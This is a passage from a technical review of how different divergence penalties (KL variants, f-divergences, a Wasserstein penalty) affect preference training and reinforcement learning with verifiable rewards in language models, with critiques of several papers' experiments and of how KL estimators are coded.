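The accompanying experiment used the same model and dialogue data, with η at about 10, 3.3 and 1.1. Calibration error grew during training, but heavier penalties slowed it. The researchers measured calibration on the choice between two responses, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model's confidence in its factual claims stays reliable.

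### When both responses become less likely

DPO's tendency to lower the probability of both preferred and rejected responses is called displacement. Pipano and colleagues attribute this to the training pairs constraining only a few responses. They show that the DPO loss is also consistent with a penalty that ignores every response outside the data. Under mild assumptions, the best policy for that penalty gives each response in the data at most c times its reference probability, where c is the probability ratio x at which f(x) is smallest. For x log x, c is 0.37. They therefore recommend functions whose minimum is at x = 1 or above.

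The position of f's minimum cannot explain why one loss causes more displacement than another, because adding a multiple of x − 1 to f moves the minimum but changes neither the divergence nor the loss. For example, KL can also be defined with x log x − x + 1, whose minimum is at 1, and the result is still ordinary DPO.

SquaredPO uses f(x) = (log x)²/2, where x is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The slope of f, (log x)/x, determines the response's implied reward. Cutting a response to a tenth of its reference probability therefore lowers its implied reward ten times as much as under DPO. The slope peaks at x ≈ 2.7, so raising a preferred response's probability beyond that point also lowers its implied reward. As a result, the loss discourages large moves in either direction for preferred responses.

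Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise online posts. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those of the original model, giving these win rates.

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO held up best under long training, but no method clearly improved on the original model. After one training pass, the three methods scored almost the same on two general benchmarks. SquaredPO still made preferred responses less likely, though by less than DPO did. Of the preferred responses whose probability fell in the first pass, 99.6% became less likely in every later pass under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

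All three methods used η = 100, a standard value for DPO. Pipano and colleagues point out that tuning η might improve SquaredPO's first-pass result. A heavier penalty might also have prevented some of DPO's decline in the later passes.

### Matching a target instead of adding a penalty

In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) first fix a target distribution p that describes the desired model, then train the policy to minimise its f-divergence from p. For a reward r, the target is the KL-optimal policy, proportional to π0 × e^(ηr).

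Minimising reverse KL from the policy to the target is the same problem as maximising reward minus a reverse KL penalty. With any other divergence, the two approaches differ. In the three-action example from earlier sections, where η = 2, the target is (0.28, 0.38, 0.34), and minimising any divergence from it gives that policy. Using forward KL as a penalty instead gives (0.27, 0.25, 0.48). Replacing the penalty therefore changes the goal, while replacing the distance to a fixed target affects only how training approaches the target and which compromise results if the model can't reach it.

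Go and colleagues derived a training rule that covers every f-divergence. The policy samples a text y, and the gradient of the divergence is the average of

f′(π(y)/p(y)) × (gradient of log π(y))

This is an ordinary policy gradient in which −f′(π(y)/p(y)) acts as the reward.

One study compared four divergences on 13 tasks, including positive sentiment, the use of a given word, gender balance and factual summaries. Most experiments used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. Reverse KL usually satisfied the preference best but gave the least varied text, while forward KL usually satisfied it least but gave the most varied text. Jensen–Shannon was a good compromise throughout. For sentiment, the order held in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

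Part of the difference comes from noise in training. The forward KL reward, p(y)/π(y), can be very large for a text y that the policy rarely produces. When the task was to include a particular word, the policies trained on forward KL ended up further from the target than the others, even as measured by forward KL. Forward KL still did worse when the model had the same architecture as the target and could match it exactly. In that test, reverse KL lost diversity early but later recovered it.

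In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) also use f-divergences, but not as penalties. Their method trains the model to separate the distribution of higher-ranked responses from that of lower-ranked ones, and f determines how it measures the separation. Total variation and reverse KL gave the best results on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Total variation's success here is no evidence that it would make a good penalty, because it cannot define a loss in the generalised DPO.

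### A penalty based on the meaning of words

Unlike the Wasserstein distance, an f-divergence such as KL does not depend on how similar two tokens are. Suppose the reference gives "cat" 98%, "kitten" 1% and "table" 1%. Swapping the probabilities of "cat" and "kitten" gives a KL of 4.4, and so does swapping those of "cat" and "table". If "kitten" is 1 unit from "cat" in meaning and "table" is 5, the Wasserstein distances for the two swaps are 0.97 and 4.85.

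The example exaggerates the problem, because a good language model describing a picture of a cat would already give "kitten" a higher probability than "table". KL would then penalise the switch to "table" more than the switch to "kitten". The Wasserstein distance helps most when the reference model gives arbitrarily different probabilities to two words that mean the same thing.

Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, turned this distance into a penalty on each token:

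1. Measure the distance between every two tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the reference model.
2. Build a table with the entry e^(−κ × distance) for each pair. A larger κ makes the approximation closer to the exact Wasserstein distance, and the experiments used 100.
3. Rescale the rows and columns in turn until the row totals match the policy's next-token probabilities and the column totals match the reference's. This is the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, and the finished table is a plan for moving probability between the two.
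4. Take the factor u that multiplied the sampled token's row, and compute φ = (log u)/κ. The paper's statement of the algorithm has a minus sign here, which contradicts its own derivation.
5. Subtract φ/η from the token's reward and train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as usual.

The value φ is the rate at which the smoothed distance grows as the token gains probability, so it has the same role as f′(x). Na and colleagues present the result as equivalent to penalising the distance itself, which is true for the gradient at a single token but only approximately true over a whole response. Their proof treats as constant a term that depends on the text so far, which the policy influences.

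With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the full table would have ten billion entries. Na and colleagues therefore keep only each token's 512 nearest neighbours. At each step they use the 128 most likely tokens under each policy plus the sampled token, and combine the rest into a single dummy token. With these shortcuts, a training step takes 2.5% longer than with KL.

### Win rates against KL and f-divergences

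The main experiments used Gemma-2B, with GPT-4o as the judge. This table gives each method's win rate against the KL-trained model.

| Penalty | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 60.8% | 61.6% |
| χ² | 54.0% | 34.4% |
| α = 0.5 | 30.4% | 52.4% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 20.4% | 42.4% |
| Total variation | 5.2% | 37.6% |
| Forward KL | 4.0% | 56.4% |

The Wasserstein penalty's advantage over KL was smaller on other models. It won 53.2% of comparisons on summaries with Gemma-7B and 56.0% on dialogue with Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat. In code generation, CodeGemma-7B solved 8.8% of problems at the first attempt when trained with the Wasserstein penalty, compared with 8.3% with KL. Each main win rate comes from five samples of 50 prompts, so its standard error is about three percentage points. If the Gemma-7B test was the same size, its result is consistent with no difference. The repeats used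 new prompts without retraining the models, so they don't show how much the results vary between training runs.

The f-divergence results are hard to trust. For these baselines, Na and colleagues subtract f(x)/x, divided by η, from each token's reward. Although the policy's average of f(x)/x equals the divergence, policy-gradient methods treat a sampled token's reward as fixed, so the correct term is f′(x), as Go and colleagues derived. The two terms differ only by a constant for KL, but they can push in opposite directions for the other divergences. If a token has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability, f′(x) under χ² is −0.9, a bonus that helps the token recover, whereas f(x)/x is 4.05, a penalty that pushes the token down further. Under forward KL, f(x)/x gives a penalty of 23. Unless the code differs from the published formula, this error could explain much of the poor performance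 of the f-divergences.

Wang and colleagues had similar trouble with PPO. Putting f(x) in the reward made training unstable for forward KL and Jensen–Shannon. They attribute the instability to the wide range of values. Training improved when they made the divergence a separate loss and differentiated it directly.

The comparison between Wasserstein and KL doesn't have this flaw, so it is the more reliable part of the study. It's less clear that sensitivity to meaning explains the gain. The two penalties had a correlation of 0.92 during training on summaries, and the Wasserstein penalty tended to be more lenient. It tracked a standard measure of semantic similarity better than KL did, but both correlations were low (0.22 against 0.17 on summaries, and 0.17 against 0.02 on dialogue). The results were also sensitive to the approximation. Using 5 rescaling rounds instead of 10 cut the win rate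 on summaries to 32.8%, and using 30 gave 53.6%.

### Do the curvature guarantees apply?

The exact Wasserstein distance is not strongly convex, so the faster rates from earlier sections don't apply to it. The smoothed version is strongly convex in the ℓ1 norm, with constant 1/κ. Smoothing adds 1/κ times the negative entropy of the transport plan, and this negative entropy is strongly convex in the plan. The smoothed distance is then strongly convex in the policy too, because two policies can't be further apart in ℓ1 than their plans.

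At κ = 100 the constant is 0.01, compared with 1 for KL. The earlier bound on the loss from reward errors, ηs²/8, becomes 12.5ηs², where s is the spread of the errors. This improves on the trivial bound s only when s is below 0.08/η, so at η = 20, the value Na and colleagues chose for summaries, the errors would have to be within 0.004 of one another. The bound that Lee and colleagues proved for cyclic preferences also becomes 100 times larger. The regret bounds from Wu and colleagues apply only to f-divergences, and Na and colleagues prove no regret bound of their own. In practice, the case for this penalty therefore depends on its win rates.

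### Equal coefficients do not give equal constraint

As earlier examples showed, a policy can move much further under one penalty than under another at the same η. This table shows how the main comparisons accounted for this.

| Comparison | Use of the divergence | Choice of η |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, film reviews | Penalty in DPO | 10 for every divergence |
| Pipano and colleagues | Penalty in DPO | 100 for every method |
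| Go and colleagues | Distance to a target | Part of the target, so the same for every divergence |
| Na and colleagues | Penalty in PPO | Best of eight values for each penalty |

Go and colleagues can fairly use the same η for all their divergences because the divergences share an optimum. Penalties are better tuned separately, and Na and colleagues are the only ones in the table who report doing so. They kept the best-performing model among the values at which training was stable, but they did not match the models on how far they had moved from the reference. For dialogue, the chosen values ranged from 20 for the α-divergence to 10,000 for forward KL. Because 10,000 was the weakest penalty setting they tried, the fact that forward KL beat KL on dialogue may show only that training with almost no penalty worked well there.

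*Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training* (2026) compares forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties in image generators under identical training and evaluation settings. Using identical settings rules out many other explanations for a difference in results, but it doesn't ensure that the penalties are equally strict.

A fairer test would train policies with each penalty at many strengths and plot quality against diversity, to compare the penalties at equal diversity. The measure on the horizontal axis should not be one of the competing penalties. With exact optimisation, no policy can earn more training reward at a given KL than the KL-penalised one, so plotting that reward against KL favours the KL penalty, just as plotting it against χ² would favour the χ² penalty.

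## Does the penalty decide how diverse a reasoning model's answers stay?

Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train models in mathematics and coding. A program checks each answer and usually gives it a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. This training often makes a model's first answer more reliable but reduces the range of problems the model can solve in many attempts. Several researchers blame reverse KL for the reduced range and recommend forward KL or Jensen–Shannon instead. In some experiments, models trained with those penalties have kept more of their earlier abilities, but the experiments also changed things other than the penalty. In theory, the strength of the penalty and small differences in reward can matter as much as the choice of divergence.

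### Success on one attempt and on many

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over problems. If a model gives n answers to a problem and c of them are correct, researchers estimate it as

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@1 is 20% and pass@3 is 53%.

A model that solves each problem on 30% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@16 of 99.7%. If, after training, it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, both figures become 60%. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern in real models, where RLVR-trained models do better than their base models with few attempts, but the base models often catch up or overtake them with many.

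The penalised objective does not itself favour this outcome. With rewards of 0 and 1, the best policy under any f-divergence multiplies the reference probability of every correct answer by the same ratio, which is at least as large as the ratio for wrong answers. The ratios average to one under the reference, so the total probability of a correct answer cannot fall. An exact solution would therefore never lower pass@k on a training problem. A real model can get worse because it uses the same parameters for every problem and learns only from the answers it happens to sample. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) likewise attributes this kind of forgetting to training neural networks on one task after another, not to reinforcement learning in principle.

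### The argument for forward KL

The usual argument compares how heavily each divergence penalises a policy for abandoning a solution. For example, the reference policy might use methods A and B equally often, while the new policy uses B much less.

| Remaining probability of B | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 | 0.39 |
| One in a million | 0.69 | 6.2 | 0.43 |
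| 0 | 0.69 | Infinite | 0.43 |

The table shows that reverse KL does penalise a policy for collapsing onto one solution, because A's probability has to rise when B's falls, although *TMPO* (2026), a paper on image generators, describes such a collapse as unpenalised. But the penalty never exceeds 0.69 here, so a large enough gain in reward can outweigh it. The same is true of Jensen–Shannon, even though Li and colleagues group it with forward KL as a divergence that preserves diversity.

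*TMPO* also points out that if forward KL is below δ, no answer's probability can differ from its target by more than √(δ/2). The same bound holds for reverse KL, so it is not a reason to prefer forward KL.

The exact best policy under any of these three penalties still gives B some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) describes this property of KL as avoiding mode collapse. By that definition, a policy that used B once in a billion attempts would not have collapsed, even though people sampling from it would almost never see B.

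### Rehearsing what the model already knows

Li and colleagues built a training method around forward KL and Jensen–Shannon, called Diversity-Preserving Hybrid RL (DPH-RL). It works as follows:

1. Before training, the model answers each question eight times. Questions with at least six correct answers (seven for Qwen models) go into a "near-perfect" set, and the others go into an exploration set.
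2. The model answers each near-perfect question once more. If this answer is correct, the method stores it. Otherwise, the question leaves the near-perfect set.
3. On exploration questions, the model trains on the reward alone, with no reference penalty.
4. On near-perfect questions, the model trains only to stay close to its starting point, as measured on the stored answers.

With forward KL, the last step raises the log-probability of the stored answers. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the model's own earlier successes, which Li and colleagues compare to rehearsal. The reference model doesn't have to run during training.

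In the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries, using 8,958 questions, of which 2,248 were near-perfect. The Bird benchmark tests the same task, while Spider tests queries in other domains. The researchers also tested the trained models on six mathematics benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64. In this table, "one answer" is accuracy when the model always picks the most likely next token. All figures are percentages.

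| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

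On Bird, pass@16 was almost the same under all three penalties and lower than the untrained model's. DPH-RL's advantage appeared on tasks outside the training data. Among these tasks, reverse KL did no better than training without a penalty on Spider, and did worse on mathematics.

The pattern was similar after training on mathematics. Llama's average pass@k on seven benchmarks fell from 55.1% to 49.6% with reverse KL, but only to 54.4% with forward KL and 54.2% with Jensen–Shannon. The average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a stronger model, rose from 65.4% to 68.0% with reverse KL, 70.4% with forward KL and 70.7% with Jensen–Shannon.

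These results are better evidence for DPH-RL as a whole than for the divergences it uses. The reverse KL baseline apparently applied a conventional penalty to all questions, while DPH-RL penalised only questions the model had mastered. A fairer test would also restrict the reverse KL penalty to mastered questions.

The penalty weights also differed: 0.01 for reverse KL and 0.2 for the Jensen–Shannon results in the table. When Li and colleagues gave Jensen–Shannon a weight of 0.01, its pass@16 was 68.1% on Bird and 80.8% on Spider, no better overall than reverse KL. They found that reverse KL weights above 0.02 held back learning too much. A penalty that applies only to mastered questions can be heavier without causing that problem.

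The choice of questions also had a large effect. When every question was in both sets, Jensen–Shannon's pass@16 rose to 76.6% on Bird and 90.3% on Spider, but its one-answer accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's. When the near-perfect set contained only the 692 questions that the model had answered correctly all eight times, pass@16 was 73.5% on Bird and 87.2% on Spider, and one-answer accuracy on Bird was 61.4%. Li and colleagues recommend this setting.

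### Forward KL as a way to explore

Deng and colleagues instead use forward KL to find solutions that the base model rarely or never produces. Their objective adds an entropy bonus to the reward and subtracts a forward KL penalty. The full method, RAPO, also flattens the reference policy where rewards are low, by raising its probabilities to a power between 0 and 1. After each round of training, the current policy becomes the new reference.

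They argue that reverse KL confines a model to answers that are possible under the reference, while forward KL does not. However, forward KL alone rarely leads a policy beyond those answers. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) prove that the best forward KL policy stays within those answers if at least one of them earns the maximum reward. In RAPO's objective, the entropy bonus, rather than forward KL, gives probability to all the others. The distinction matters little in practice, because a language model normally gives every token some probability.

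Qwen2.5 models were trained on 8,000 mathematics problems and tested on AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year. RAPO-light leaves out the flattening, so it tests forward KL more directly. The table gives pass@1024 in percent.

| Method | 3B, AIME 2024 | 3B, AIME 2025 | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.6 | 60.0 | 77.7 | 64.6 |
| GRPO with reverse KL | 65.6 | 64.6 | 74.4 | 65.7 |
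| RAPO-light | 66.1 | 70.6 | 68.8 | 80.0 |
| RAPO | 63.0 | 65.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 |

RAPO-light beat reverse KL in three of the four comparisons and lost the other by nearly six points. One problem is worth about three points, so only the 14-point gain on AIME 2025 is large. The reverse KL model also solved 25% of the 2024 problems and 17% of the 2025 problems that the 7B base model failed in all 1,024 attempts, though the base model could still have had a small chance of solving them.

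Other direct comparisons give conflicting results. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better than forward KL on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, possibly because forward KL kept the answers more random than is useful in mathematics. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports that forward KL worked clearly better, but its penalty measures distance from a modified copy of the current policy rather than from a fixed reference.

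Claims about forgetting can also conflict because they concern different targets. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that reverse KL preserves a model's earlier knowledge better than forward KL. Its comparison is between ways of moving a model towards a new target, where forward KL takes probability away from old behaviour to cover the new. In DPH-RL the target is the old model, so covering it preserves old behaviour.

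### Two correct strategies and a small reward gap

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that researchers should first ask whether the best penalised policy is diverse at all. Under reverse KL, the ratio between the probabilities of any two answers in that policy is

(their ratio under the reference) × e^(η × difference in reward)

At the exact optimum under reverse KL, two correct answers that earn the same reward keep their original probability ratio, so one that was 15 times as common as the other stays 15 times as common at any η. GX-Chen and colleagues note that this is also true for forward KL. A rare correct solution therefore grows by the same factor as a common one, although *SAGE* (2026) describes reverse KL as suppressing rare solutions even when they are correct.

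The result is different when rewards are unequal. Suppose two correct strategies, A and B, are equally common under the reference policy, but A earns 1 and B earns 0.99, perhaps because the reward includes a small deduction for length. This table gives B's probability under the best penalised policy.

| η | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 48% | 45% |
| 100 | 27% | 29% | 15% |
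| 1,000 | 0.005% | 4.8% | 0.002% |

At η = 10, all three penalties keep both strategies. At η = 1,000, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, B almost disappears under reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon. The chance of using B at least once in 16 attempts is 54% under forward KL and 0.07% under reverse KL.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues concluded that diversity depends mainly on the penalty's strength, the rewards and the reference probabilities, not on the type of KL. The example supports this at small η, but at large η the type clearly matters. The abstract of the paper's later conference version does list the type of penalty among the factors that determine the best policy.

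Their remedy changes the reward instead. An answer counts as good if its reward is above a threshold, and every good answer receives the reward of the most common one, z, plus a bonus of (1/η) log(π0(z)/π0(answer)). Under reverse KL, this makes all good answers equally likely. For the method that was 15 times rarer, the bonus at η = 1,000 is only 0.0027.

In one test of the idea, Qwen2.5-3B had to output a random integer that was either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one number, usually the 1 that the base model already preferred. With the modified reward, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often. The runs with the ordinary penalty lost more diversity than the theory predicts, since equal rewards should have preserved the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Random drift during training probably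 contributed.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues that the reward term causes the collapse and that KL only counteracts it. It proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's probability, so that rare successes count for more.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026) formalise the point about reward gaps in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. They define a strategy as a group of solutions that training tends to reinforce or suppress together, and assume that each strategy has a fixed reward. They prove that, with a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty, the best policy puts nearly all its probability on one strategy if η times the gap between the best and second-best rewards is large enough.

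The theorem does not give a threshold for η, but the two-strategy example gives a rough idea of it. To put 99% of the probability on A, η times the reward gap must reach about 4.6 under reverse KL, 3.5 under Jensen–Shannon and 49 under forward KL. At η = 1,000, these correspond to gaps of 0.0046, 0.0035 and 0.049. The gap must therefore be about ten times as large under forward KL as under reverse KL, but the probability still eventually concentrates on A. The theorem does not apply if two strategies tie for the best reward.

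Huang and colleagues propose prompting the model with four different approaches to solving each question and penalising any approach that grows faster than the others. With this technique, Qwen3-4B reached 56.7% accuracy on AIME 2026, compared with 43.3% for the best of the other training methods. Adding only the prompts to those training methods brought little or no improvement.

### How the code can change the penalty

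In practice, training software estimates the divergence from sampled tokens. With x as the probability ratio for a single token, two estimates are common:

- **K1:** log x
- **K3:** 1/x − 1 + log x

Averaged over tokens from the current policy, both equal reverse KL. Many developers prefer K3 because it varies less and is never negative.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) explains that an estimate with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. Changing the policy changes both the value of x for each token and which tokens the policy samples. If developers subtract the estimate from the reward, the gradient includes only the change in sampling. If they add it to the loss, the gradient includes only the change in x, because the software treats the samples as fixed.

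GRPO usually adds K3 to the loss. For a given token, the gradient of K3 is (1 − 1/x) × ∇log π(a), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Since 1/x = π0(a)/π(a), the average over fresh samples is

Σ π(a) (1 − π0(a)/π(a)) ∇log π(a) = Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) − Σ π0(a) ∇log π(a)

The first sum on the right is zero because it is the gradient of Σ π(a), which is always 1. The remaining term is the gradient of −Σ π0(a) log π(a), which differs from forward KL only by a constant. Training therefore minimises forward KL, even though the number the developer sees is an estimate of reverse KL.

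This result holds for each token, given the text so far. It does not give the forward KL between whole responses, because the current policy, not the reference, generated that text. It also requires samples from the current policy, so it is only approximate when the model learns from answers generated by an older version of itself.

The same calculation for one token gives the penalty in the other cases. The last column shows Shah and colleagues' results from training 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics.

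| Estimate and position | Penalty that training minimises | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | None, on average | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL | Stable |

Putting K1 in the loss is the coding error mentioned earlier, which fails to enforce the penalty. Putting K3 in the reward is worse, because it rewards an increase in forward KL. If a token's probability has fallen to a tenth of its reference value, K3 is 6.7, so the model loses reward whenever it samples that token and learns to sample it even less often.

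Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward, the only version with the correct gradient for reverse KL, gave higher accuracy on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. They measured average accuracy, so their results do not settle which penalty keeps answers more diverse.

These details affect the earlier comparisons. Deng and colleagues call their baseline GRPO with reverse KL, but if it used GRPO's usual code, it was already minimising a token-level forward KL. Their forward KL estimate, (1/x) log(1/x) − 1/x + 1, has a similar problem. If the software differentiates it on fresh samples, the result is the gradient of the average of (log x)²/2 under the reference, not of forward KL. SquaredPO, from the previous section, is based on the same function. DPH-RL avoids the problem because its stored answers come from a fixed policy, so it is correct to treat the samples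 as fixed. Its reverse KL baseline may still have been affected.

### Training without a reference penalty

Some RLVR recipes have no reference penalty. One is DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Li and colleagues used as a baseline. It relies on clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability too far in one update. The usual limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times the probability under the policy that produced the samples. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28 and trains only on questions whose sampled answers include both successes and failures.

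Like the mirror descent updates described earlier, clipping limits each step but not the total distance. A token that starts at 1% and grows by a factor of 1.2 in each of 20 updates reaches 38%. DAPO's higher limit lets rare tokens grow faster, but it can also destabilise training. When Li and colleagues used it to train Llama on mathematics, training crashed and they had to return to the usual limit.

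Li and colleagues also explain why DPH-RL drops the penalty on difficult questions. If the starting model performs badly on a question, staying close to it can keep the trained model from finding a better solution. The penalty is also less needed to protect against over-optimisation when a reliable checker supplies the reward.

Removing the penalty made little consistent difference to accuracy in tests by Huang and colleagues. On the MATH-500 benchmark, Qwen3-4B scored 81.6% with GRPO without a penalty, 82.2% with KL and 81.8% with Jensen–Shannon. In the same order, the scores were 40.0%, 40.0% and 43.3% on AIME 2025, and 43.3%, 43.3% and 40.0% on AIME 2026. In their long training runs, accuracy on AIME 2026 eventually collapsed both with and without these penalties.

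A reference penalty may be more useful when training is asynchronous, meaning that some copies of the model generate answers while another learns from them. The answers then come from an older policy, and Shah and colleagues found that a KL penalty can keep such training stable.
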